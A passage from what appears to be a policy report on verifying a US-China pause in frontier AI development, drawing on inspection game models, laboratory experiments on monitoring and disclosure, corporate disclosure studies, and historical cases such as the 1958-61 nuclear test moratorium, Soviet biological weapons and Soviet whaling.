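Coe and Vaynman compare two states that might accept the same inspections. In one, civilian firms own the sites and a free press has already reported much of what an inspector would see. In the other, the military owns the sites and the government conceals the state of its forces, its economy and any dissent within its ranks. The second state loses more from the same inspection because it was hiding more. This is why the United States tended to favour inspections during the Cold War and the Soviet Union tended to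 resist them.

Inspections can also harm the open side by exposing its weaknesses and secrets. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because they would have shown how weak its own forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In 1951, a CIA report recommended protecting American secrets by limiting inspections, although it described inspections as the only way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

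In AI, an open leader's most valuable secrets are probably its companies' training methods. If a follower's inspectors learned these methods, the follower would catch up faster and the response window would shrink, as in Gan's model. Equal inspection rights could therefore expose the closed side's political and military secrets and end the open side's lead.

Inspecting only the opaque side would be cheapest, but few governments would agree to be the only one inspected. Germany accepted one-sided inspection after the First World War because it had lost, and Britain and France thought the supervision worked while it lasted. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections while the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons. Stafford and Trager recount that many of the states without weapons objected that the treaty was discriminatory, but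 joined after winning a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology.

China has not lost a war to the United States and has no obvious reason to accept a lesser status, so it would presumably want compensation. In the running example, each side gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing. The opaque side would accept exposure that reduced its payoff by up to 1.5, and the transparent side could in principle offer it nearly 1.5 from its own gain. That leaves considerable room for a bargain, provided that the inspections don't also tempt the transparent side to end the pause.

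Unequal inspection might be easier to accept if the same rule applied to both sides. They could agree that inspectors will visit any large data centre whose use the inspectors can't confirm from public sources. Most of the visits would go to the opaque side, which could reduce them by publishing more.

An opaque side that intends to comply can also accept heavier penalties in exchange for fewer visits. If its payoff when caught fell to zero, the visits it has to admit would drop from about 39% of periods to 20%. This trade protects its secrets, because every visit exposes them, while a penalty harms it only if imposed. However, Coe and Vaynman note that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because even a side that complies may be punished.

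In principle, a third party could avoid the trade-off by carrying out the inspections and reporting only "complying" or "not complying". But both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and keep everything else it learned secret. Any closed government will remember that the United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspectorate in Iraq.

### Doubt that feeds on itself

How much inspectors learn by accident depends on the technology as well as the state. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can tell a weapon from its civilian counterpart and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the military. Technologies that are hard to tell apart need closer inspection, and inspecting deeply integrated ones exposes more secrets. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to identify and not deeply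 integrated. Biological weapons present problems on both counts, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs, and the building around it may be full of trade secrets.

Large AI data centres fall in between. They are hard to hide, but a single cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of one training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

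Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argued in August 2026 that these difficulties make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians on the other side, some of whom never wanted an agreement, use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Each step is familiar from nuclear negotiations, where opponents of a full test ban could treat any conceivable method of evasion as proof that verification was hopeless.

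AI could speed up the cycle. Better analysis catches more cheating, but it also extracts more information from seemingly harmless data. A series of simple reports on chip use, combined with satellite pictures and hiring records, might reveal a laboratory's whole research schedule. The inspected state also has to consider what future systems could infer from data it hands over today. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can make agreement harder.

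Daley doesn't estimate how strong the feedback is, though the outcome depends heavily on it. Suppose the open side asks for 10 more visits a year, the closed side responds by showing less on each visit, and the open side then needs 5 more to learn as much as before. If each later round is also half the size of the one before, the total levels off at 20 extra visits a year, which might be tolerable, but if the rounds don't shrink, the demands never stop. Daley's own case is fairly favourable. The two sides agree to declare large training runs in advance, which gives warning without capping anyone's progress, and he assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become permanent.

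His remedy, which he calls filterability, is to separate the signal that a side is complying from everything else a monitor might pick up. The inspected side should be able to check for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Filtering lowers the third column of the table above and leaves the second unchanged. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a small precedent. Coe and Vaynman describe how American negotiators devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles made there.

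Chips that could prove how their owners had used them might allow similar filtering for training runs, but Daley calls it conjecture that filtering would hold up against a determined state. Filtering also doesn't limit what intelligence services can work out from other sources. He therefore wants both sides to test proposed monitors together before they settle their negotiating positions, with agreed assumptions about how someone might cheat and published ranges of uncertainty. This might prevent some invented objections, but it wouldn't settle how much remaining doubt a government should accept, which he regards as a political choice.

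### Restraining a rival without verification

A leader may be able to restrain a rival that it can't inspect. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between the two sides stays the same. In return, the laggard does no research. If either side breaks the bargain and the other notices, both go back to racing. The laggard keeps gaining knowledge without having to do the research, and the leader is sure to be the first to reach transformative AI, the breakthrough that decides the race. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting.

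In two versions of the model, only one side can hide its work. In the first, the laggard can try to get ahead through secret research while still receiving the leader's technology. It can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose the research. The bargain can still hold, because a small chance of winning may not be worth the expense of secret research. In the second version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it has to share one on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but a leader that has had a run of bad luck may have nothing to share, and the laggard can't tell that from cheating.

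Sharing technology is sometimes a better way than paying money for a leader to persuade a laggard to stay out of the race. If the leader pays, its lead keeps growing until the laggard can no longer compete, and the leader then has no reason to go on paying. A laggard that expects this won't agree to stay out. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

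If ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing, the bargain may work only for a narrow range of gaps between the two sides, and it may not work for any gap unless the stakes of the final breakthrough are high. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. The bargain also requires secret research to be unattractive, so the breakthrough must be far off, or accidents must be likely or very harmful.

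Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed a milder form of sharing, shared AI research, as one possible product of the two countries' September talks. Stafford and Trager's full bargain would be much harder to agree on because it restrains only the laggard. The leader keeps developing the dangerous technology, while the laggard accepts second place permanently, which Goldstein and Salib say China will not do. An opaque laggard would also have good reason to take the shared technology and keep working in secret if self-improving AI is only a year or two away, as *AI breakout time* says.

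## Experiments in the laboratory and in company disclosure law

The models so far assume that rivals calculate well and expect each other to do the same. Experimenters have tested parts of this assumption by paying volunteers to play similar games, and the volunteers often keep cooperating where the theory predicts that cooperation will be difficult. Economists have also studied companies that had to start publishing more about themselves. These companies had much more at stake than the volunteers, but the economists couldn't control what else was changing around them.

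### Two players with a blurred view of each other

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had volunteers at New York University play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On average, each player got about 42 points a round if both cooperated and 20 if both cheated. A player who cheated on a cooperator got 50 and left the cooperator with 12. Each round had a one-in-ten chance of being the last, so a game lasted about ten rounds. The players then got new partners and started again.

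Three groups played the same game with different information. The cooperation rates below come from the last four games, when the players had some practice.

| What a player sees after each round | Players | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other player's true choice | 66 | 65% | 46% |
| Reports on both players, each wrong 10% of the time, which both can see | 68 | 73% | 58% |
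| A report on the other player only, wrong 10% of the time | 72 | 61% | 46% |

The third group cooperated as often as the group with perfect information, although theory suggests it should have had the most trouble, because neither player knows what the other has seen. A player who gets a bad report can't tell whether the other cheated, and the other doesn't know there is anything to explain. The group with shared but unreliable reports did better than the group with perfect information, and the difference was statistically significant.

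The players managed this by ignoring isolated bad reports. In ten rounds of unbroken cooperation, the second group had an 88% chance of seeing at least one false report of cheating. If both players had answered the first one by cheating for the rest of the game, they would have kept only 37% of the gain from steady cooperation. The most common cooperative strategies let a single bad report pass in both groups with unreliable reports, but not when information was perfect.

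Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, found the same habit when the noise was in the actions, so that players who meant to cooperate sometimes defected by accident. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies did not retaliate for a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing. FORRT's replication atlas, in an entry also titled *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, records one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded.

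The effect of noise on the amount of cooperation is less settled. Aoyagi and colleagues note that a little noise raised cooperation in Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's experiment. They also note that cooperation fell steadily as noise increased in an earlier experiment of their own, where the reports were points on a continuous scale instead of good or bad.

In all these games, both players had equally accurate information about each other. The results suggest that a pause could survive a fair number of false alarms if governments were as patient as the volunteers. They are weaker evidence about an opaque rival, because even the players with the worst information got a report every round that was right 90% of the time, whereas the transparent side in the earlier example had an 11% chance of discovering a breakout by the opaque side within a year.

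### When only one player is hidden

Goeschl and Jarke (2014), in *Trust, but verify?*, come closer to studying unequal visibility, using a game that resembles the inspection games in the previous section. They recruited 152 students in Heidelberg and put them in fixed pairs for twelve rounds. In each round, one player, here called the investor, decided whether to trust their partner. If the investor refused, each got 15 tokens. If the investor trusted and the partner cooperated, the investor got 30 and the partner 25. If the partner cheated, the investor got 5 and the partner 50.

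The investor's choice was always visible, but in two of the three groups the partner's choice stayed hidden unless the investor checked. Partners never learned whether the investor had checked.

| | Partner's choice always shown | Checking is free | Checking costs 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which investors trusted | 64% | 69% | 71% |
| Share of those rounds in which they checked | Automatic | 100% | 47% |
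| Investor's share of the joint payoff, last six rounds | 45% | 45% | 39% |

Goeschl and Jarke expected less trust when checking was expensive but didn't find it. The two players together earned about as much as before, even after paying for the checks, but the partner, whose actions were hidden, took a larger share. Investors mostly checked in the early rounds and relaxed if they liked what they saw. Partners guessed this, and some waited until the second half to cheat. In the next-to-last round, the investors' share fell to 27%.

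A rough calculation made for this report shows why the investors checked in the wrong rounds. A partner gains 25 tokens by cheating once. If a check catches the cheating and the investor never trusts again, the partner loses 10 tokens in each remaining round. With six rounds left, a 42% chance of a check is enough to deter cheating. With three left, it takes 83%, and with two left, even a certain check is not enough. Checks therefore needed to become more frequent as the game went on. The same is true in Gan's model, where the response window shrinks. A government that watched an opaque rival closely for the first year of a pause and then cut the monitoring budget would repeat the students' mistake.

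The opaque side had a modest advantage in this experiment. On average, investors who had to pay for checks still got about 20 tokens a round, more than the 15 they would have had by always refusing. Unlike the transparent side in this report's version of Gan's game, they didn't abandon the bargain, partly because they didn't expect the cheating. Their estimates of their partners' honesty were no lower than those in the other two groups.

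An opaque side might also resent being watched and cooperate less because of it. Drouvelis, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2021), in *Should transparency be (in-)transparent?*, tested whether people react badly when they find out that someone has been watching them. They had 176 students in Birmingham play fifteen rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first and the second might see that move before choosing. Both learned the result after each round.

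In half of the experimental conditions, the first player also found out whether the second had looked. Players cooperated 72% of the time when the looking was visible and 58% when it was hidden, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a regression that used every round, the increase in full cooperation was about 16 percentage points and was significant. The watched players showed no sign of taking offence.

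Drouvelis and colleagues think that looking reveals character. A player who intends to answer cooperation with cooperation has a reason to look, while one who will cheat regardless does not. Players who behaved like reciprocators in a later test had looked 88% of the time, compared with 71% for the rest. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the gap in cooperation was at least as large (69% against 50%, though not significant on its own) when a computer decided who would look and looking therefore revealed nothing about character. The first player may simply find it easier to interpret the other's behaviour after learning what the other knew.

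A transparent side that stops first would like some sign that its rival is paying attention. The laboratory experiments don't include the risk that the rival is also looking for secrets.

### Choosing to be seen

Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon (2024), in *Voluntary versus mandatory information disclosure in the sequential prisoner's dilemma*, let the player whose honesty was in doubt choose to become more visible, an option nobody had in the previous two experiments. Their 386 participants in Brussels and Lille played thirty rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner. The first player could refuse to play, cooperate or cheat, and the second player then responded. Some first players could see a record of how often the second player had cooperated. The researchers deliberately set high rewards for cheating.

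| Second player's record | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| Never shown | 11% |
| Always shown | 26% |
| Shown if the second player agrees | 24% |
| Always shown, but lost 10% of the time | 16% |
| Shown if the second player agrees, but lost 10% of the time | 21% |

Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure. Second players with good records usually showed them, and first players inferred that those who didn't show their records were likely to have bad ones. When disclosure was voluntary, first players cooperated 46% of the time if they saw a record and 19% if they didn't. When it was compulsory and records were hidden only by chance, the drop was much smaller, from 37% to 27%.

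This result is what the unravelling argument predicts, but it is a little surprising because people in earlier disclosure experiments were often too trusting of those who kept silent. Kirchsteiger and colleagues point out that the hidden fact in those experiments was a matter of chance, such as a randomly drawn number, whereas here it was the player's own past behaviour. If the distinction carries over to AI, silence about whether a training run has stopped should arouse more suspicion than silence about how good a model is.

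First players may even have been slightly too harsh on silent players, who would have answered cooperation with cooperation 35% of the time but received less cooperation than players who showed similarly bad records. This difference nearly disappeared after the first ten rounds. Records in the experiment were free to show and always true, which limits how much encouragement an honest opaque government can take from this result. When records could be lost at random, neither form of disclosure produced a statistically clear improvement over no disclosure.

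Openness was riskier in the experiment in Kamei's *Voluntary Disclosure of Information and Cooperation in Simultaneous-Move Economic Interactions*. 292 Durham University students were divided among seven versions of a game in which two players simultaneously decided how much of a 20-unit endowment to put into a joint account. Each unit contributed paid 0.8 to both players. If both contributed everything, they got 32 each, and if both contributed nothing, they kept 20 each. If one contributed everything and the other nothing, the contributor got 16 and the other got 36. In the main versions, players could reveal what they had contributed in the previous round before making their decisions.

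When the computer paired players at random, those who hid could exploit those who disclosed. When it paired disclosers with each other, they cooperated about as much as players who were required to disclose, and they earned more than the players who hid. Even then, a fair number still hid, contributed little and earned little. A one-unit charge for disclosing, 5% of the endowment, strongly changed behaviour.

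The two experiments are compatible. Kirchsteiger and colleagues' disclosers moved second, so they could respond to cheating by cheating themselves, and they had nothing to lose by showing a good record. Kamei's disclosers had to commit before they knew what the other player would do. Voluntary openness therefore looks safest for a side that can respond quickly. It also looks better for a group than for a pair, because several AI companies could agree to deal only with others that disclose, while the United States and China can't choose a different rival.

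Information also doesn't deter players who would cheat anyway. *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation* (Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse, 2021) reports that seeing a partner's past behaviour may not by itself raise cooperation, and its estimates suggest that some players always cheated.

### Companies that had to publish

Company law can require openness from one firm and not from its rival. Germany was unusual in that most of its private firms ignored their duty to publish financial statements until a reform in 2006 made ignoring it more expensive. Bernard (2016), in *Is the risk of product market predation a cost of disclosure?*, used the period before the reform to study which firms chose not to publish.

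Bernard suspected that the firms feared predation, in which a competitor cuts prices or spends heavily on advertising to force a weaker rival out of business. A firm's accounts show how long it could survive such an attack. The firms that had the most trouble raising money were more likely to avoid publishing until the reform, which fits this explanation. These firms had a weakness to hide, as the unarmed small power does in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

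The comparison is better evidence of which firms hid their accounts than of why they did. A struggling firm may also want to keep its accounts from customers, suppliers or its own staff, and small firms may not have thought about rivals at all. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is Financial Disclosure Worth It for Private Firms?* (2024), which describes a field experiment with more than 25,000 German private firms, notes that there is little systematic evidence on whether such firms understand the consequences of disclosing.

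*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) examines how requiring firms to publish financial statements affects innovation. European rules impose this requirement on firms above certain thresholds, and the study uses those thresholds to separate the effect of the rules from other differences between firms. Compulsory publication reduced the number of firms that innovated and the average firm's spending on innovation, but not the industry's total spending. Competitors, suppliers and customers learned from the published accounts, and the larger ones learned most, so innovation became concentrated in fewer, mostly bigger companies. A German reform produced similar results. According to Chicago Booth's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies*, the effect was strongest for small firms in niche markets with few competitors.

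The unchanged total is the most worrying part for AI restraint. If disclosure rules discourage one developer while its rivals benefit from what it reveals, the work may move elsewhere without slowing. Big AI companies are probably less exposed than the small European firms were, and disclosing accounts is different from disclosing training methods. But the finding supports the earlier advice to make a stop visible while keeping the methods secret.

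### Disclosure that helps rivals hold back

Companies sometimes publish more than they have to because they want their rivals to read it. In 2008, the head of the truck-rental company U-Haul complained that its main competitor, Avis Budget, had not followed its lead on prices. The complaint came on a call with investors that anyone at Avis Budget could listen to. The example comes from *Is the Cost of Transparency in Financial Markets Corporate Collusion?* (2020), a summary by Thomas Bourveau, Guoman She and Alminas Žaldokas of their research on whether companies use public statements to coordinate.

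Firms that secretly agree to keep prices high face the same problem as rivals in a pause, even though their restraint harms the public, because each gains from the others' restraint and is tempted to cheat. *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism* (2020), by Bourveau and colleagues, examines how firms responded when secret agreements became riskier. Since 1993, many countries have passed or strengthened leniency laws, which offer amnesty to a cartel member that gives prosecutors key evidence. The sample consists of American listed companies from 1994 to 2012, according to HKUST (2022), the university where co-author Žaldokas worked. The study measures each industry's exposure to the new laws based on which countries it traded with.

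After cartel enforcement tightened, companies published more detail about their customers, contracts and products. These changes were associated with higher profits later. Marx (2019), discussing *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, mentions two of the signs: companies talked more about their products on investor calls, and they less often asked the regulator to keep important sales contracts confidential. The interpretation is that firms stopped making secret agreements and began to coordinate in public without an agreement.

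If that is right, public statements can partly replace an agreement. An AI company could announce that it was delaying a training run and let its rivals draw their own conclusions. If the company were listed, the threat of shareholder lawsuits would make the announcement more believable. But the sample contains only listed companies, so it can't show whether a company that has to speak carefully in public could coordinate with one that doesn't have to speak at all. The link with later profits may also have other causes.

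By contrast, *Greater Disclosure Harms Cartels* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) summarises a study which found that international cartels broke down earlier when firms had to report more transparently. The post attributes this to disclosure making joint action harder and encouraging members to cheat on each other.

The two findings may differ because of who chooses the information. The companies Bourveau and colleagues studied decided for themselves what to add, and they presumably picked details that helped rivals to coordinate. A reporting law makes companies disclose whatever it covers, including information that makes cheating more attractive. Cartels have also been selective about what they share. As Aoyagi and colleagues recount, the producers of citric acid, lysine and vitamins worked hard to share their sales figures with one another, because sales were what each had promised to limit.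 The equivalent for an AI pause would be figures on computing used for training. A company's accounts would be a poor substitute, and a rival could use them to see when the company was weak enough to overtake.

### Few rounds and catastrophic stakes

Much of the cooperation in the laboratory depended on future rounds. When Goeschl and Jarke's investors could see everything, 78% trusted in the first round and 22% in the last. In Drouvelis and colleagues' experiment, cooperation in the last round was 60% or more when players chose whether to look, but 35% or 47% when a computer chose for them. In Kirchsteiger and colleagues' game, two strangers without records both cooperated only 11% of the time. If self-improving AI is close, governments may have few chances left to reward or punish each other, and these lower figures would then be a better guide than the averages.

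In all of the experiments, a player who got away with cheating was better off. None included a risk that a race would ruin both players, so they can't show how fear of a shared disaster would affect behavior. Such fear could give each side a reason to hold back even in the last round. The company studies don't include this risk either. When a firm fails after publishing its accounts, the market survives, and lawmakers can change a disclosure rule they think is too harsh, as the European Union did for very small firms in the early 2010s.

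Players also lost little by being patient, because the stakes were small. In Aoyagi and colleagues' game, a cooperator whose partner cheated lost about 30 points and could recover them in less than a round and a half of renewed cooperation, so it was sensible to let the first bad report pass. A government that let the first sign of a breakout pass could spend much of its response window waiting for the second.

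## The historical record of restraint between open and closed states

Governments have tried restraint with rivals they could not easily monitor, with far more at stake than in laboratory experiments. In the five cases below, the opaque side was the Soviet Union, Iraq or China. Only the first case was a race to develop a new technology, so it is the closest parallel to AI.

### The nuclear test moratorium

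In March 1958, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. By early November all three had stopped, and their negotiators were in Geneva trying to agree on a permanent ban. During the talks, only their own declarations bound them. In December 1959, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound but would give notice before testing. The Soviet Union promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did.

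Either side could detect a large atmospheric explosion from abroad, but a small underground one was much harder to detect. In 1958, scientists from both blocs concluded that a network of 170 control posts would catch 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*), but nobody built the network. In July 1961, a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told President Kennedy that it did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly. According to the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, some Soviet activity looked suspicious but was equally consistent with other work, and Moscow could have tested underground without leaving any clue for American intelligence.

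Soviet officials could learn much more about American intentions from the newspapers. A Gallup poll in July 1961 found that Americans favoured resuming tests by more than two to one, and a leading congressman publicly urged Kennedy to announce them. That month, reporters toured the Nevada test site and wrote about tunnels for underground explosions. These details come from *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a history by a scientist who helped run the American tests.

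Even so, the open side also kept some of its experiments secret. From January 1960, Los Alamos carried out 35 underground experiments in which conventional explosives compressed small amounts of uranium or plutonium, to check that an accident could not set off a warhead. Thorn and Westervelt (1987), in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, put the largest release of nuclear energy at the equivalent of 0.4 pounds of explosive. Eisenhower had approved the experiments and decided that they were not weapon tests. He had also said publicly that "laboratory-type experiments" would continue, but hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed the underground experiments for more than a decade. If American intelligence had detected similar Soviet experiments, some officials in Washington would surely have called them cheating.

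The two sides prepared very differently for the end of the moratorium. A US intelligence estimate of 7 September 1961 (Office of the Historian, *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61*) concluded that the Soviet Union had been preparing its test sites for many months. The United States dismantled most of what it needed for tests in the Pacific, and on 30 June 1961 it disbanded the task force that ran them. The weapons laboratories wanted to prepare for tests in Nevada, but Ogle describes officials limiting them to work the press would not notice, because they feared the United States would seem to be negotiating in bad faith. Some digging went ahead there, funded from the budget of a seismic research programme.

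On 30 August, Moscow announced that it would resume testing. American intelligence learned of the announcement beforehand, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and officials began drafting a reply. Starting on 1 September, the Soviet Union set off 45 explosions in 65 days. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not begin atmospheric tests until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union did.

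The Soviet Union's head start in testing gave it some advantage, but not a decisive lead. Kennedy said in his address of 2 March 1962 (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962) that the tests had not given Moscow nuclear superiority but had given its laboratories data to work on for two or three years. The Office of the Historian's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group*, an American assessment from January 1962, judged that Soviet designers would need more tests to match the lightest American warheads.

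### Secret preparation and mutual suspicion

The moratorium fits Gan's model only in part, although it is often remembered as a successful breakout. The Soviet Union prepared in secret and then tested openly. According to Ogle, neither country tested weapons during the moratorium itself, although Moscow could probably have got away with small tests. Panofsky's panel thought the Soviet Union would need at least three to four years of extensive secret testing to overtake the United States. In Gan's model, even poor detection deters a breakout that slow.

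The United States could not restart testing quickly. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1962) worried that Moscow might spend another year or more preparing in secret, carry out a second burst of tests and then repeat the process. He also thought that an open society could not stay ready in the meantime, because good scientists would not wait around for an experiment that might never happen. His administration had studied a permanent standby and found it "impossible of execution". The two states therefore differed in readiness as well as visibility, and Gan's model doesn't include the difference in readiness. A closed state can order its laboratories to prepare for years without having to explain, as an open state must, why it is preparing to do what it has promised not to do.

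Mistrust was also weakening the moratorium before anyone broke it. When the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked his American counterpart, Dean Rusk, whether he thought the Soviet Union was testing, Rusk replied that it was difficult to know and that a negative was always hard to prove. On 8 August, Panofsky told the National Security Council that a country could always conceal its tests with enough effort. Kennedy had no evidence of a Soviet breach, but the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council* records his view at the same meeting that the United States should clearly resume testing fairly soon.

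American openness did little to reassure Soviet leaders. According to the September estimate, they had expected since the spring that the United States would soon resume nuclear testing. They were close to right, since American politicians were publicly demanding it and Kennedy was leaning towards it in private.

But mistrust probably explains less of the Soviet decision than of the American mood. The estimate says Soviet leaders went ahead even though they could see by July or August that Washington had not decided on early tests. Their military wanted to develop missile defences, and Khrushchev wanted to put pressure on the West over Berlin. When he told his scientists in July that tests would resume, only Andrei Sakharov openly objected, according to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Sakharov argued that more tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security.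 In a trust dilemma, evidence that the Americans were still holding back should have made Khrushchev more willing to wait, so his choices by the summer of 1961 look more like those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the episode as a success that ended in failure, and says doubts about verification, domestic pressure to test and the contest for world opinion troubled the talks throughout. Still, the moratorium lasted almost three years without inspectors or a treaty.

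### Three inspections or seven

Inspections were the obvious remedy, but the two sides failed to agree on them over the next two years. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. They first asked for 20 visits a year, enough to sample about a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory, and in May 1961 they offered to accept as few as 12. The Soviet Union had proposed three in August 1960. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, it withdrew that offer in November 1961, then proposed two or three in February 1963, when the United States was asking for seven.

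The gap was narrower than it looked. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy would have considered six or even five. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought an imperfect test ban was less risky for the country than none. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, and Senate conservatives insisted on a system that nobody could evade. Earlier American data, later found to be wrong, had also suggested that underground tests were much harder to identify than the scientists had thought in 1958. Overestimating a rival's ability to hide violations can damage an agreement as much as the ability itself.

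The Soviet objection had less to do with tests. Khrushchev called Western scientists who favoured inspections agents for introducing spies. In his memoirs he explained, more revealingly, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This fear of exposure is central to both Coe and Vaynman's model and the model of strategic ambiguity.

The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the others' tests without their permission. It left out underground tests, the only ones that required inspectors. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested in the atmosphere again, but both routinely tested underground, and the treaty did little to slow their development of new weapons. Because the treaty limited only tests that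 both could detect, it didn't matter that one country was more open than the other, but the negotiators gave up much of the restraint they had sought.

### Biological weapons

The United States, the open side, gave up biological weapons first, while the Soviet Union continued its programme in secret. President Nixon renounced the weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks and turned its main research centre at Fort Detrick over to other work. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned developing or possessing them but provided for no inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

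Outsiders could read about the American closures in newspapers and congressional testimony, but they could see almost nothing of the Soviet programme, which expanded after Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of it operated through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Washington publicly raised its suspicions the next year, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, seventeen years after the convention came into force.

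Although a country that wanted biological weapons would hardly have destroyed its own, many Soviet officials assumed after Nixon's decision that the Americans had moved the work somewhere else. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no evidence of it. His own organisation hid weapons work behind a civilian front, so it was natural for him to suspect the Americans of doing the same. Closing a known laboratory is not a costly signal in Kydd's sense to someone who thinks the laboratory has a secret replacement.

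In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to open non-military biological sites to one another, but the visits did not restore trust. Western visitors met evasion in Russia, and Russian visitors made their own accusations after touring American and British pharmaceutical plants. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military laboratories, and the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s. A later attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention also failed, which Daley attributes partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

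Gan's model predicts Soviet conduct well, because a breach that outsiders were unlikely to detect was tempting. It predicts the American response less well. The United States did not resume making biological weapons in 1980, when it suspected a breach, or in 1992, when it was sure of one. American officials had concluded in 1969 that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so restraint was worthwhile whatever Moscow did. The same would hold for AI only if a government believed that the most dangerous systems were of little use to it, or so dangerous that it wouldn't want them even if its rival had them.

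The Soviet Union's gains from the programme are hard to identify. The weapons have no confirmed use in war, and the state could not use them to deter anyone without admitting they existed. The programme was costly, and its exposure did lasting harm to trust in the convention.

### Soviet whaling

Under a convention signed in 1946, whaling countries agreed to catch limits and reported their own catches to the International Whaling Commission. The Soviet Union reported false figures. Other countries could see its factory ships leave port, but not what they caught in the Southern Ocean. Soviet officials could read the other countries' figures, some of which were also false.

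After the Second World War, Soviet fleets killed roughly 180,000 whales that they never reported, about a third of their total catch. They reported killing 2,710 humpback whales in the southern hemisphere but actually killed more than 48,000. Crews had production targets and could earn bonuses for exceeding them. Whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand ran out of humpbacks in the early 1960s, and people there suspected the Soviet fleets but could not prove it. Soviet biologists had kept the real numbers, and Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to Yeltsin, made them public in 1993.

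Governments had been discussing international observers since the 1950s, but Soviet whaling fleets did not begin to carry them until 1972. Many of the observers were from Japan. Large-scale falsification mostly stopped, although some cheating continued. Some of the decline in falsification would have happened anyway, because by 1972 far fewer whales of the most valuable species were left to catch. But the change was abrupt enough that the observers probably deserve much of the credit.

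Soviet whaling is the closest match to the version of Gan's game with unequal detection rates. Honest reports from other countries could not deter the Soviet fleets, but an observer on board raised the detection rate for the side that was cheating. With a fixed number of visits, a crew can wait for the last one to end before cheating, and a resident observer prevents this. Observers were easier to accept on whaling ships than they would be in a weapons laboratory, which has more secrets to protect, but governments still took well over a decade to get them aboard.

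The false catch figures also misled the people recommending limits, because scientists used them to estimate how many whales remained. None of the models captures this harm. In an AI pause, governments might similarly rely on a rival's false account of what its models could do when deciding what limit on computing power is safe.

### Iraq before 2003

Iraq had to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons after losing the Gulf War in 1991. That summer it secretly destroyed most of what it had left, without inspectors present or proper records, which made it very hard to show that it had done so. UN inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years.

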